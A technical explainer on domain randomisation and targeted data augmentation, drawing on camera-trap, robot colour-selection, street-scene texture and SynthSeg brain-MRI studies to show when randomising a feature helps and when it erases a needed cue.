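$$C=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\,\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

With domain-invariant augmentation, the expected excess error is exactly *C*, regardless of the number of domains (Theorem 4). Redrawing the habitat breaks its link to the label in every training example, so the regression gives habitat a weight of zero, and adding more domains treated the same way cannot change that.

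Without augmentation, the expected excess error is at least

$$C\left(1-\frac{D}{p_{\text{dom}}}\right)$$

when *D* is smaller than *p*<sub>dom</sub>, the number of dimensions that vary between domains (Theorem 1). A million photographs from ten cameras still show only ten backgrounds, too few to work out which features of a background matter. Generic augmentation has the same lower bound, because flipping a photograph supplies no new background.

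With targeted augmentation, the expected excess error is at most

$$C\left(\frac{1}{D}+\frac{2\,(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D\,(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$$

where *p*<sub>robust</sub> is the number of useful dimensions and *r* is any number between 0 and 1 for which *D* exceeds 2(*p*<sub>robust</sub> + 2) log(4*Dp*<sub>robust</sub>)/(1 − *r*)² (Theorem 2). This bound shrinks roughly in proportion to log *D*/*D*, and the misleading dimensions do not enter it at all.

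If 5 dimensions are useful and 500 are misleading, γ² is 10, and τ² and ‖β<sub>robust</sub>‖² are both 1, then *C* is 10/11, or about 0.91, and the excess errors are as follows.

| Training domains | Domain-invariant (exactly) | No augmentation (at least) | Targeted (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.73 | No bound |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

In this example, habitat contributes a variance of 1 to the label. Even the best model has only noisy information about habitat, which leaves an error of 0.09. A model that ignores habitat has an error of 1, which is 0.91 higher.

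The 0.73 arises similarly, because a hundred domains can cover at most 100 of the 505 dimensions. The regression learns nothing about the other 405, about 80% of the total, so it does no better there than one that ignores habitat, and 80% of 0.91 is 0.73. The 0.73 is a lower bound, which alone could not prove that leaving the data unaltered beats domain-invariant augmentation, but the terms it omits add less than 0.002 at 100 domains.

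Targeted augmentation avoids both problems. Redrawing the 500 misleading dimensions makes the regression ignore them, so it has only 5 dimensions to learn from 100 domains. The theorem gives a bound only for 108 or more domains, but the bound is loose. An approximate calculation from the exact formula in the proof gives an excess error below 0.001 even with 100 domains.

All three augmentations leave the object unchanged. If a program also redrew *x*<sub>obj</sub>, then by the same reasoning the error would increase by ‖β<sub>obj</sub>‖², again regardless of the number of domains. Recolouring a signal lamp without changing the label is an example of this more serious mistake.

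### Animals and bird calls on new backgrounds

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on a network that sorted photographs from 243 camera traps into 182 classes. They cut out each animal and pasted it onto a photograph with no animals in it. In the over-broad version, the background could come from any training camera. In the targeted version, it came only from cameras that had recorded the same species, which changed the trees but roughly preserved the habitat.

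They ran a similar experiment on recordings of 31 bird species from nine microphones in the north-eastern United States, Hawaii and the Amazon. They turned each clip into a spectrogram, an image of pitch over time, and pasted the call onto a recording without birds. This background recording came either from any region or from the same region as the call, where it might include the same local insects. They also shifted the spectrogram's colours to imitate different microphone settings.

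The table gives macro F1, a score out of 100. For each species, F1 combines the share of its examples that the network finds with the share of the network's predictions of that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Training data | New cameras | Familiar cameras | New microphones | Familiar microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
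| Unaltered | 30.2 | 46.5 | 27.8 | 70.0 |
| Pasted on any background | 34.7 | 47.1 | 33.7 | 76.0 |
| Pasted on a suitable background | 36.5 | 50.2 | 37.8 | 75.6 |

Ignoring habitat lowered the score by 1.8 points at new cameras and 4.1 at new microphones. Both gaps are nearly three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. To check that habitat was the cause, the researchers also pasted animals only onto backgrounds from the same country. The score at new cameras was 36.7, almost the same as with the species rule.

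The over-broad version did as well as the targeted one on microphones from the training set, so a team that tested only on those would not have noticed the loss.

Still, pasting animals and calls onto any background was much better than leaving the data unaltered, achieving about 70% of the full gain at new cameras and 60% at new microphones. This seems to contradict the linear model, in which randomising everything that varied was worse than doing nothing. The results may differ partly because the researchers altered only some of the training examples, with a probability they tuned between 50% and 90%. Habitat therefore remained somewhat useful as a clue, much as texture did when Geirhos and colleagues mixed ordinary photographs with repainted ones.

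The amount of data also matters. The theorems assume unlimited examples, so Gao and colleagues simulated the same linear model with limited data. With 100,000 examples, the results followed the theory. With 5,000 examples from a few domains, domain-invariant augmentation beat both unaltered data and generic augmentation, but fell behind them as the number of domains grew. A regression with so little data picks up many accidental patterns, and ignoring every feature that varies protects it from them. A team that has little data and cannot tell habitat from incidental detail may therefore do better to randomise both than neither, provided it leaves the object intact.

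### Stained tissue and larger models

The largest gain was on slides of tissue that may contain a tumour. Hospitals stain their slides in slightly different shades, and in the three training hospitals the shade happened to correlate with the label. The targeted augmentation varied the dye colours but kept the shapes of the cells. It raised accuracy at a new hospital from 65.2% to 90.5%, while the best generic augmentation reached 75.3%.

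This experiment did not test randomisation that was too broad, so it shows the benefit of randomising a misleading feature but gives little evidence about the harm of losing a useful one. Colour was safe to vary here because the diagnosis depended on the shapes of the cells.

Gao and colleagues also tried training methods that leave the images unaltered and push the network to treat all domains alike. Three of these methods scored between 27.8 and 30.3 on new cameras, no better than ordinary training.

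The networks in these experiments were small by current standards. When Gao and colleagues started from CLIP, a larger model pre-trained on images and their captions, targeted augmentation raised accuracy on the tissue slides only from 96.0% to 97.1%. It raised the score on new cameras from 43.5 to 45.5, so the method still helped after pre-training. *Connect Later* (2024) also reports that combining pre-training with targeted augmentation scored 0.9 points higher on new cameras than targeted augmentation alone. Gao and colleagues did not test the over-broad augmentation with CLIP, so their results don't show how much losing habitat information would reduce a stronger model's accuracy.

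### Excessive invariance

A model that has lost a feature it needs will give the same answer to two images that call for different ones. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, named this failure excessive invariance. If *D*(*x*) is the model's answer to an image and *o*(*x*) the right answer, it occurs when an image *x* and an altered version *x*\* satisfy

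$$D(x^*)=D(x)\quad\text{but}\quad o(x^*)\neq o(x).$$

Excessive sensitivity is the opposite of excessive invariance. An overly sensitive model changes its answer when the right answer has not changed. Research on deliberately misleading images had mostly studied this failure, typically by adding faint noise that makes a network misread a picture. Domain randomisation is also used to reduce excessive sensitivity, but too much of it can cause excessive invariance.

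In one of their experiments, the researchers took a standard set of handwritten digits and added a single bright pixel at the left edge of each training image, whose position indicated the digit. A ResNet made no errors on these images. When the researchers removed the pixel, it misclassified 74% of the test images, although the digits were just as legible. In a second version, each digit had its own type of background texture in training, and the test images paired digits and textures at random. The error rate was 88%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits.

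Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of this to the cross-entropy loss. Once the pixel has brought the loss close to zero, learning the digit's shape can hardly lower it further, so training does little to make the network learn the shape. They added a second term to the loss that penalises the network for leaving information about the digit in internal activity it does not use for its answer. With this term, the error rate without the pixel fell from 57% to 35% for a network of the same design.

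The network in this experiment ignored the digits' shapes, even though nobody had randomised them, because the pixel's position was an easier clue. Randomising that position would have removed the shortcut, so randomisation can correct excessive invariance as well as cause it.

Training a network to tolerate small changes can also go too far. In the extreme case, a network that gave every image the same label would tolerate any change but be useless. In a follow-up study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) made small changes to images of handwritten digits that turned some of them into different digits. One method changed about 26 pixels per image on average, and human judges saw a new digit in 55% of the results. Networks trained to tolerate small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to keep giving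 the original digit's label.

### How much invariance is too much?

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, proved a result that does not depend on a linear model. They divide a network into a part *g*, which turns the image into an internal representation, and a part *h*, which predicts the label from that representation. Some *h* can be optimal in every domain if and only if *g* keeps all the information in the image about the features that determine the label. If training makes *g* discard a lamp's colour, no *h* can recover it. They give the example of a traffic light, where random colour shifts change the information on which the label depends.

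Their theorem covers features that determine the answer, such as the lamp's colour. Habitat does not determine an animal's species, and their assumptions exclude cases where the animal is too blurred to identify without seeing its habitat. Gao and colleagues' theory covers those cases.

Removing information can hurt a model much more on some kinds of image than on others. Vuong and colleagues trained networks on pictures in three styles, with a penalty for keeping information about the image, and tested them on a fourth style. Raising the weight of the penalty from 1 to 100 barely changed accuracy on photographs (97.7% to 97.5%), but accuracy on sketches fell from 82.6% to 44.1%. Sketches contain little besides shape, and Vuong and colleagues argue that such a penalty favours simple cues, such as texture and background, over shape.

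*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a similar pattern on the same kind of data. It used a penalty to push a network towards the same internal representation for every style. As the penalty grew, the representation carried less information about a picture's style. Accuracy on the new style rose to a peak at a moderate penalty and then collapsed, because strong alignment also removed structure that the labels depended on. These studies used penalties instead of random images, so their numbers do not carry over to domain randomisation. They do suggest that designers should expect the best level of invariance to lie somewhere between none and complete, and test to find it.

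### Where the theory falls short

The linear model stores the useful and misleading features as separate lists of numbers, so a program can resample one without changing the other. In a photograph, the habitat and the number of trees occupy the same pixels. To separate them, Gao and colleagues needed an outline of every animal and a rule based on which cameras had photographed which species. Even this preserved habitat only roughly, because a camera that has never photographed a leopard may still be in an area where leopards live.

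Simple alterations often affect several kinds of feature at once. In *D-GAP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) blended the pixels of images from different domains. Blending alone improved classification of galaxies from a new telescope survey, from 54.3% to 68.2%, but lowered accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital, from 91.4% to 69.8%. It probably blurs the shapes of cells, on which the diagnosis depends. Designers can seldom tell from an alteration's formula alone which features it will damage.

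The theorems also concern average error. Gao and colleagues assume that new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains, so a cue that is usually right is worth using. A model that relies on habitat might well misidentify an African elephant that escaped from a zoo in Guatemala. Gao and colleagues consider such cases unlikely for wild animals, and their results show that guarding against them lowers accuracy on images from ordinary new cameras.

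For a driverless car, one rare error may matter more than a small gain in average performance, so a designer might deliberately randomise a cue that is usually reliable, as in the earlier example of placing some pedestrians on the road.

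## What happens when colour or texture carries the meaning?

A robot trained on images with random hues coped well with coloured lighting, but it chose between a red ball and a blue one no better than chance. A street-scene model trained on randomly restyled images scored better overall than one trained on the originals, but it labelled more than a quarter of the pavement as road. The researchers in both cases also tested a remedy.

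### Robots under coloured light

Watanabe and colleagues wanted robots to keep working when someone shines a coloured spotlight on the scene. They trained two versions of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated table-top tasks. They trained the first on the original demonstrations. For the second, they randomly altered the camera images but kept the robot's movements the same. They shifted hue by up to 180 degrees in either direction, so any colour could become any other. They also multiplied saturation (the strength of the colours) by 0 to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3, and changed contrast and sharpness slightly.

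The researchers chose ranges that kept the scene visible and avoided images that were almost entirely white or black. But a red ball can turn blue while the scene stays visible. When every hue shift is equally likely, a model can no longer identify a ball from its apparent hue alone.

Each version attempted 500 simulated episodes in each of three task groups. The table gives success rates in per cent. The "hostile spotlight" was chosen to make the robot fail.

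| Tasks | Training images | Normal light | Random spotlights | Hostile spotlight | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Unaltered | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Randomised | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| LIBERO-Object | Unaltered | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | Randomised | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| LIBERO-10 | Unaltered | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
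| LIBERO-10 | Randomised | 50.2 | 49.2 | 47.2 | 47.8 |

Judged by the spotlight tests alone, the randomisation was a clear success. With it, coloured light barely affected the robot's performance, and performance in normal light fell little except on LIBERO-10.

When Watanabe and colleagues removed all colour from the camera images, the randomised model did as well as before, scoring 90.5% on LIBERO-Object compared with 89.8% in colour. The unaltered model fell from 89.4% to 10.0%. They concluded that the randomised model had learned to discard colour.

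The grey images alone show only that the model could do these tasks without colour. A model that used colour whenever it was available could also have passed, because LIBERO tasks rarely require a robot to choose between objects of the same shape. Grey images were also fairly familiar to the model, since about one in 20 of its altered training images would have kept less than a fifth of its original saturation. The model trained on unaltered images may have failed just because it had never seen a grey image.

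### Red ball or blue ball?

Watanabe and colleagues then gave a real robot arm a task that required colour. A red ball and a blue ball of the same shape lay in two of four possible positions, and a written instruction specified which ball to pick up. The researchers trained each version on 240 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm. They added a third version, whose training images varied in saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness over the same ranges but kept their original hue.

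Each version made 80 attempts in normal light and 80 under a coloured spotlight. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the number of attempts.

| Training images | Success, normal light | Wrong ball | Success, spotlight | Wrong ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.8% (69–86%) | 2 | 21.3% (14–31%) | 14 |
| Randomised, including hue | 48.8% (38–60%) | 37 | 37.5% (28–48%) | 40 |
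| Randomised, except hue | 95.0% (88–98%) | 0 | 88.8% (80–94%) | 2 |

Randomising hue lowered success in normal light by 30 percentage points. With this training, the robot could still find and lift a ball, but it could not identify the one the instruction meant. It picked up the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, about what a coin toss would give. Wrong-ball grasps made up 90.2% of its 41 failures.

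The same randomisation had looked useful on an easier task, in which the robot put a single red ball into a black bin. Success rose from 67.5% to 77.5% in normal light and from 0% to 67.5% under the spotlight, with 40 attempts in each condition. Only the increase in normal light could be due to chance.

Watanabe and colleagues froze SmolVLA's visual encoder, the part that turns an image into features, during training. The randomisation therefore could not have degraded the encoder, although they describe it as doing so. The later parts of the model, which turn features into movements, must have stopped using colour, though information about it may still have been reaching them.

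Repeating the experiment with a second model, π0.5, gave much weaker results. In normal light, π0.5 succeeded in 47.5% of 80 attempts after training on unaltered images (interval 37–58%), 40.0% with hue randomised (30–51%) and 51.3% with hue left alone (40–62%). These intervals overlap too much to rank the three versions.

All three versions of π0.5 picked up the wrong ball about as often as the right one, including the version trained on unaltered images, which made 38 right choices and 35 wrong ones. π0.5 had therefore never learned to choose by colour in this task, so it had no such ability for hue randomisation to remove or for unaltered hue to preserve. Watanabe and colleagues suspect the model's pre-training is the cause, but they did not test this. The evidence that randomising hue does harm, and that leaving hue unaltered prevents it, therefore comes only from SmolVLA.

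### Why leaving hue alone worked

Leaving hue unchanged prevented the confusion between red and blue. The version trained this way also did better in normal light than the one trained on unaltered images. Only 2 of the 17 failures after training on unaltered images were grasps of the wrong ball, so most of the improvement came from avoiding other failures, such as missed grasps.

A harder version of the task used red and pink objects, which have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness. The remedy still randomised both of these. Even so, the model trained with hue left alone succeeded in 82.5% of attempts in normal light, compared with 65.0% after unaltered training and 50.0% with hue randomised. Each model had only 40 attempts, so the lead over unaltered training could be due to chance. Under the spotlight, the model trained with hue left alone succeeded in 72.5% of attempts,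 and in all 11 failures it grasped the wrong object.

The robot could probably still tell red from pink by comparing the two objects, because the program altered the whole image and the pink object usually remained paler. Shifting the hue of the whole image also keeps a red ball and a blue ball different, but the shifted image does not show which one was originally red.

A real coloured lamp tints white and grey surfaces, and a network can use that tint to work out the colour of the light, as the networks of Flachot and colleagues did. A hue shift leaves white, grey and black unchanged, so these surfaces do not show how far the other colours have moved. A hue shift is therefore a poor imitation of coloured light, and it removes some of the evidence a robot would need to correct for the change in colour.

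The remedy protected the robot from coloured spotlights even though it left the hue of the training images unchanged. To find out why, Watanabe and colleagues trained variants that also fixed a second property or narrowed the ranges, and tested each with 40 attempts per lighting condition. None of the variants picked up the wrong ball in normal light. Under the spotlight, the full remedy had a success rate of 88.8%, compared with 60.0% when brightness was also fixed and 45.0% when saturation and brightness varied over narrower ranges. Large changes in brightness seem to have provided much of the protection without the harm caused by hue shifts.

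### How much can hue vary?

Watanabe and colleagues did not combine their wide brightness and saturation ranges with a small hue shift, so their results do not show how much hue variation SmolVLA would tolerate. The software they used shifts hue by at most 18 degrees by default, which leaves red and blue far apart.

Other developers use small hue shifts too. *GenPA* (2026), a robot-control system, changes hue by at most 0.04, or about 14 degrees if it uses the usual scale, where 1 is the whole colour wheel. *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (2026), which trains models to name a car's colour, limits the shift to about 10 degrees. It also visually inspects altered images to check that each car still looks the same colour.

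Another option is to vary only the property the model should ignore. In *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed a robot model whose structure makes it ignore uniform changes in brightness but still allows it to use hue. They also point out that robots can lose colour information without randomisation. Some systems use point clouds, which record the three-dimensional positions of surfaces but often not their colours.

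Images of traffic lights can tolerate little change in hue. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) describes a simple program that reads a light's state from the pixels inside its outline, mainly by checking whether the bright ones fall within set ranges of hue. It does not check which lamp is lit. Its answers agreed with human labels for 97.8% of 11,318 traffic lights, so colour alone is nearly enough to read them. A random hue shift of up to 180 degrees would make the program useless. Most of its errors involved yellow, whose range overlaps slightly with red's, so even a modest shift might cause one to be mistaken for the other.

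A program can safely change a traffic light's colour if it also changes the label. *TigAug* (2025), which generates images for testing traffic-light detectors, turns red lights green and green lights red, and updates the labels to match. It then flips the light upside down so that red stays at the top. This keeps the images realistic, but it could also let a detector pass by relying only on the position of the lit lamp.

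### Road, pavement and grass

Roads and pavements are both flat and often grey, and they run side by side, so a model that labels street scenes may need their surface texture to tell them apart. In *Texture Learning Domain Randomization for Domain Generalized Segmentation*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2023) studied the effects of randomising that texture during training.

In one study, researchers trained networks to label every pixel in images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, then tested them mainly on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken mostly in Germany. During training, a program redrew each game image in the style of a randomly chosen photograph and kept the labels. This preserved edges, so the outlines of roads and cars still matched the labels, but removed most of the original texture.

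A network trained only on restyled images labelled 27.6% of pavement and 11.6% of terrain, such as grass, as road. Kim and colleagues then trained a network on both original and restyled images, with two extra losses that encouraged it to learn texture, and the errors fell to 19.6% and 6.9%. Either mistake could lead a driverless car onto ground that is soft or meant for pedestrians.

The next table shows what each part of the training contributed, measured in mIoU. BDD100K and Mapillary are also sets of real photographs, while Synthia comes from another simulator.

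| Training | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | Synthia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 36.1 | 31.4 | 30.9 | 37.4 |
| Restyled images | 39.5 | 39.2 | 43.5 | 32.0 |
| Both | 43.6 | 43.9 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| Both, with the texture losses | 47.6 | 44.9 | 48.8 | 39.4 |

Restyling alone improved the score on every set of photographs, so it helped the network cope with the reality gap. On Synthia it lowered the score by more than 5 points, perhaps because the two simulated worlds share textures that are less common in real streets. Using both kinds of image gave better scores on all four sets than using either alone. Some of this gain may have come from more training, since the network probably processed twice as many images at each step.

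### How the texture losses work

Training on the original game images teaches the network about texture, but it may learn patterns peculiar to the game. For instance, a simulator might use the same few asphalt patterns on every road, and a network that memorised them would perform poorly on real asphalt. Kim and colleagues designed their two losses to make what the network learns about texture more general.

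Both losses use a Gram matrix, a table that describes texture without recording where anything is. Each layer of the network produces many maps, and each map shows where one visual feature appears, such as fine speckles or thin lines. If *F*<sub>i</sub> is one of these maps written out as a list of numbers, an entry in the Gram matrix is

$$G_{ij}=F_i\cdot F_j.$$

The entry is large when features *i* and *j* both appear strongly in the same places. Because the calculation sums over every place in the image, moving a patch of asphalt from left to right barely changes the total.

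The texture regularisation loss guards against memorising the game's textures. It feeds each original game image to the network being trained and to a frozen network that has already learned from ordinary photographs, then penalises differences between their Gram matrices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}=\sum_{l}\frac{u_l}{C_lH_lW_l}\,\big\lVert G_l^{\text{frozen}}-G_l^{\text{trained}}\big\rVert_2.$$

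The sum runs over the network's layers. *C*, *H* and *W* are the number, height and width of a layer's maps, and the weight *u* is smaller for deeper layers, which hold less information about texture. The penalty pushes the network to keep representing asphalt with the features that the frozen network learned from real photographs.

The texture generalisation loss exposes the network to a wider range of textures by training it to produce similar Gram matrices for each restyled image and the photograph that supplied its style. A mask restricts the comparison to matrix entries that clearly increased after restyling, so the loss does not overwrite what remains of the original texture.

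On Cityscapes, the regularisation loss alone raised the score from 43.6 to 46.9, the generalisation loss alone raised it to 46.4, and the two together raised it to 47.6. When Kim and colleagues applied the same losses to the full feature maps instead of the Gram matrices, the score was only 45.7. This supports their view that the network benefited from texture in particular.

Training on original images still worked better with a substantial share of restyled ones. The Cityscapes score fell to 44.3 when original images had 90% of the weight in the main training loss, but only to 46.6 when restyled images had that weight. Kim and colleagues infer that shape is the main cue and texture a useful supplement.

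The network still represented texture after training on restyled images. By one estimate, texture accounted for 32.0% of the third layer's representation after training on restyled images alone, and 33.8% after the full method. The difference was more visible in the networks' decisions, where heat maps showed that the network trained only on restyled images relied mostly on edges, while the one trained with the full method also used the surfaces between them.

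### Did restyling make road and pavement harder to tell apart?

Kim and colleagues' comparison shows that a network can do better by learning texture as well. It does not show that restyling made networks more likely to confuse pavement with road, because they did not report how often a network trained only on the original game images made that mistake.

A later experiment suggests that restyling usually helps with these surfaces. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) trained networks on images from the same video game. They drew 80% of the training images from a set restyled with 10,000 paintings and 20% from the originals, and also varied the colours. The table shows their larger network's average scores on the same three sets of real photographs.

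| Class | Original images | Mostly restyled images |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 52.7 | 84.6 |
| Pavement | 23.4 | 43.0 |
| Terrain | 22.7 | 35.4 |
| Traffic light | 29.0 | 36.6 |
| Train | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Average of 19 classes | 30.5 | 41.4 |

The scores for road, pavement and terrain all rose sharply. A network trained only on game images evidently learns textures that suit real streets so poorly that it does better when training disrupts them. The loss that Kim and colleagues measured therefore means that the network improved less than it could have, whereas the loss of colour in SmolVLA removed a skill the model had learned from unaltered images.

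Retaining some original images may also matter less than the earlier ablation suggested. When Eisenhardt and colleagues replaced a fifth of the restyled images with originals in a test with a smaller network, the average score rose only from 32.5 to 33.0. They still warn that restyling can erase the difference between classes distinguished by texture and can damage small objects. With a medium-sized network, traffic lights improved by only 3 points while the average rose by 13.

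Newer models score much higher on the same test. The model in *Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Jeon, Hong and Byun, 2025) scored 70.1 on Cityscapes after training on the video game, compared with 47.6 for Kim and colleagues' model. The newer model used a much larger network that had already been trained on images paired with text.

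Randomising appearance contributed little to this progress. In an ablation on a smaller network, strong colour changes, blur and noise raised the average score only from 55.0 to 55.4. The largest gain came from a component that describes the conditions in each image, such as night-time, so that the model can take them into account instead of ignoring them.

Models can still confuse road and pavement, however. Jeon and colleagues show photographs in which two earlier language-based models mistake one for the other, including a scene where the surfaces have similar colours and textures. Their own model gets these examples right, but they chose the examples and do not report how often each model makes the mistake.

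### A better average can conceal a worse distinction

In both main experiments, randomisation improved an overall score but left the model poor at a distinction that could matter for safety. An average over 19 classes can hide a large change in one of them. If the score for pavement fell by 19 points and nothing else changed, the average would fall by only 1. Some distinctions do not affect the average at all. These street-scene tests put red and green traffic lights in the same class, so a network could lose the ability to tell them apart without lowering its score.

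Standard street-scene tests, like the LIBERO tasks, generally need little colour, so their scores would barely change if a model lost colour information. In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) trained and tested networks on grey versions of Cityscapes. Removing colour lowered the score by only 1.0 point for a convolutional network and 1.9 points for a transformer, and it made no measurable difference on images from the CARLA simulator.

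Texture mattered more, particularly inside large areas such as roads and buildings. In CARLA, a network that had learned only from texture and colour labelled 89.8% of the pixels inside such areas correctly, compared with 82.6% for one that had learned from shape and colour. On Cityscapes, the texture and colour network scored 75.1% and the shape and colour network 88.6%. Mütze and colleagues explain that CARLA's textures are unusually informative because they are few and distinctive. Restoring the simulator's textures is therefore not enough, because a network can use a texture as a shortcut in the simulator when the same texture is a weaker, though still real, clue on the street.

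Testing a model on blurred or noisy images may not reveal whether it can still use texture. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) measured how 23 street-scene and indoor models performed with shape or texture removed. A model's ability to use texture predicted its performance on corrupted images less well than its ability to use shape did. A model could therefore pass a robustness test and still be weak at separating surfaces by texture.

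### Evidence from systems in use

None of these studies tested a deployed robot or driverless car. Watanabe and colleagues used one arm in a laboratory, with coloured balls and a few fixed spotlights. The street-scene researchers scored the networks' labels on stored photographs. A car might also detect a kerb with a laser scanner or look up the edge of the road on a map, so a wrong label would not always lead to a wrong movement.

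Current robot models use augmentation that changes or removes colour. For example, *MolmoB0T* (2026), a family of models trained in simulation for use on real robots, randomly alters the colours of its training images and turns some of them grey. Its models may still learn to use colour, because colour remains useful in training if most images keep recognisable colours.

In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) blended random photographs into the training images of the robot-control model π0.5. They then measured its success on 1,662 simulated tasks that changed the background texture, lighting, layout, camera position or image noise. The best method raised average success from 73.9% to 81.7%, but no task category tested whether the robot could pick out an object by its colour.

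The most direct experiment for driving would be to train the same model with and without wide hue shifts and compare how often each version mistakes a red light for a green one. None of these studies did this, so the size of the risk on the road remains unknown.

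## What do medical scans show about the gain and its limits?

A network trained only on artificial brain scans with random brightness can outline healthy anatomy in many kinds of real scan. On the kind of scan that networks trained on real images handle best, it is almost as accurate as they are. Disease is harder to outline. It may be missing from the training images, or the randomisation may have removed the brightness that marks it. Studies of white-matter lesions support both explanations. For tumours and strokes, there is no direct evidence that random brightness removed a useful cue.

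### Why brain scans suit the method

The same brain can look very different in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans, depending on the scanner and its settings. In a T1-weighted scan, white matter (the brain's wiring) is brighter than grey matter, which contains most of the nerve cells' bodies. White matter is darker than grey matter in T2-weighted scans and in FLAIR scans, which are similar but also darken the fluid around the brain. A network trained on one type of scan often fails on another. To save time, hospitals also record a few thick slices, at differing angles, which adds to the variety.

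Shape and position are good guides to which tissue a scan shows, but brightness alone is a poor one. Chalcroft, Pappas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Synthetic Data for Robust Stroke Segmentation* that the brainstem is in the same region in everyone, whereas strokes vary in number, size, shape and place. A network can find the brainstem without learning its typical brightness, but it may need to learn how bright strokes typically are to find them.

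### How SynthSeg makes a training scan

Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, trained a network to outline brain structures without showing it a single real scan. They started from 1,020 label maps, three-dimensional images that record which tissue is at each point. People had drawn 20 of them by hand, and software had made the rest from real scans. For each training image, the program goes through these steps:

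1. It picks a label map at random, then rotates, stretches, shears and smoothly warps it to imitate differences between people.
2. It draws an average brightness μ between 0 and 255 and a spread σ between 0 and 35 for each label. It then draws the brightness *G* of each voxel *v* (a three-dimensional pixel) from the normal distribution for that voxel's label *L*(*v*):

$$G(v)\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_{L(v)},\,\sigma^2_{L(v)}\big).$$

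3. It multiplies the image by a smooth random field, so that some regions are brighter than others, and randomly changes the overall contrast.
4. It chooses a slice direction, thickness and spacing, blurs the image and discards detail to match, then enlarges the result to the original grid.
5. The network receives this image and tries to recover the warped label map.

The spread σ produces the noise. White matter may be black in one image and pale grey in the next, and most images do not look like real scans. As with other simulated images, the labels match each image exactly, so a label map that follows its original brain imperfectly is still usable. However, according to *SIAM* (2026), which describes a newer tool of the same kind, training tolerates random errors at label boundaries but not systematic ones.

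### Accuracy on anatomy

Billot and colleagues scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which compares a predicted region *A* with the reference region *B*:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

A perfect match scores 1, and regions that do not overlap score 0. The table compares SynthSeg with a network of the same design trained on real T1-weighted scans. It also lists the best score achieved by any of three methods that adapt to each new type of scan.

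| Test scans | Number | Trained on real T1 scans | Best adaptive method | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, hand-labelled collection also used in training | 15 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| T1, older people, some with Alzheimer's disease | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| T1, seven other collections | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| T2 | 15 | Not usable | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| FLAIR, 5 mm slices | 2,393 | Not usable | 0.73 | 0.78 |
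| CT (X-ray scans) | 6 | Not usable | 0.71 | 0.76 |

SynthSeg's Dice score was 0.03 lower than the specialised network's on the scans that network handled best, but SynthSeg also worked on types of scan the other could not handle at all. FreeSurfer, a standard software package, produced most of the reference outlines. It scores only 0.85 to 0.88 against hand-drawn outlines, so small differences between the top scores mean little.

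Training on wide ranges of brightness and resolution made the network more accurate. When Billot and colleagues retrained it for each type of scan, with brightness and resolution matched to that type, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on average. It fell by 2.1 points when they limited the average brightness to between 50 and 200, with less spread. They suggest that wide variation makes up for wrong assumptions in the generator, such as normally distributed brightness within a tissue.

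SynthSeg can also detect the shrinkage that Alzheimer's disease causes in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. Billot and colleagues measured the hippocampus in 50 patients and 50 healthy people, and expressed the difference between the groups in standard deviations. On sharp T1 scans, the difference was 1.38 with FreeSurfer and 1.40 with SynthSeg. On FLAIR scans with thick slices, it was 1.24 with SynthSeg but only 0.53 with an older adaptive method. Randomising brightness during training had not removed this sign of disease, because the sign depends on the size of the hippocampus.

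*Robust machine learning segmentation for large-scale analysis* describes SynthSeg+, a later extension of SynthSeg that is up to 1.6 points more accurate on low-resolution scans but up to 1.4 points less accurate on sharp ones. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis*, a 2025 review, lists uses of domain randomisation beyond brain MRI, including ultrasound and microscopy.

### A missing class or an erased cue?

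SynthSeg's generator can produce only the structures in its label maps. If tumours are a *missing class*, meaning that no map contains one, then no training image does either, and the network is not trained to distinguish a tumour from an oddly shaped piece of healthy brain.

A different fault, the *erased cue*, occurs when the maps contain the disease but the program draws its brightness independently of the other tissues. A lesion in white matter is normally dark on a T1 scan and bright on a FLAIR scan. With random brightness it may be either, so the network cannot learn which to look for. It can still use the lesion's shape, position and visible boundary.

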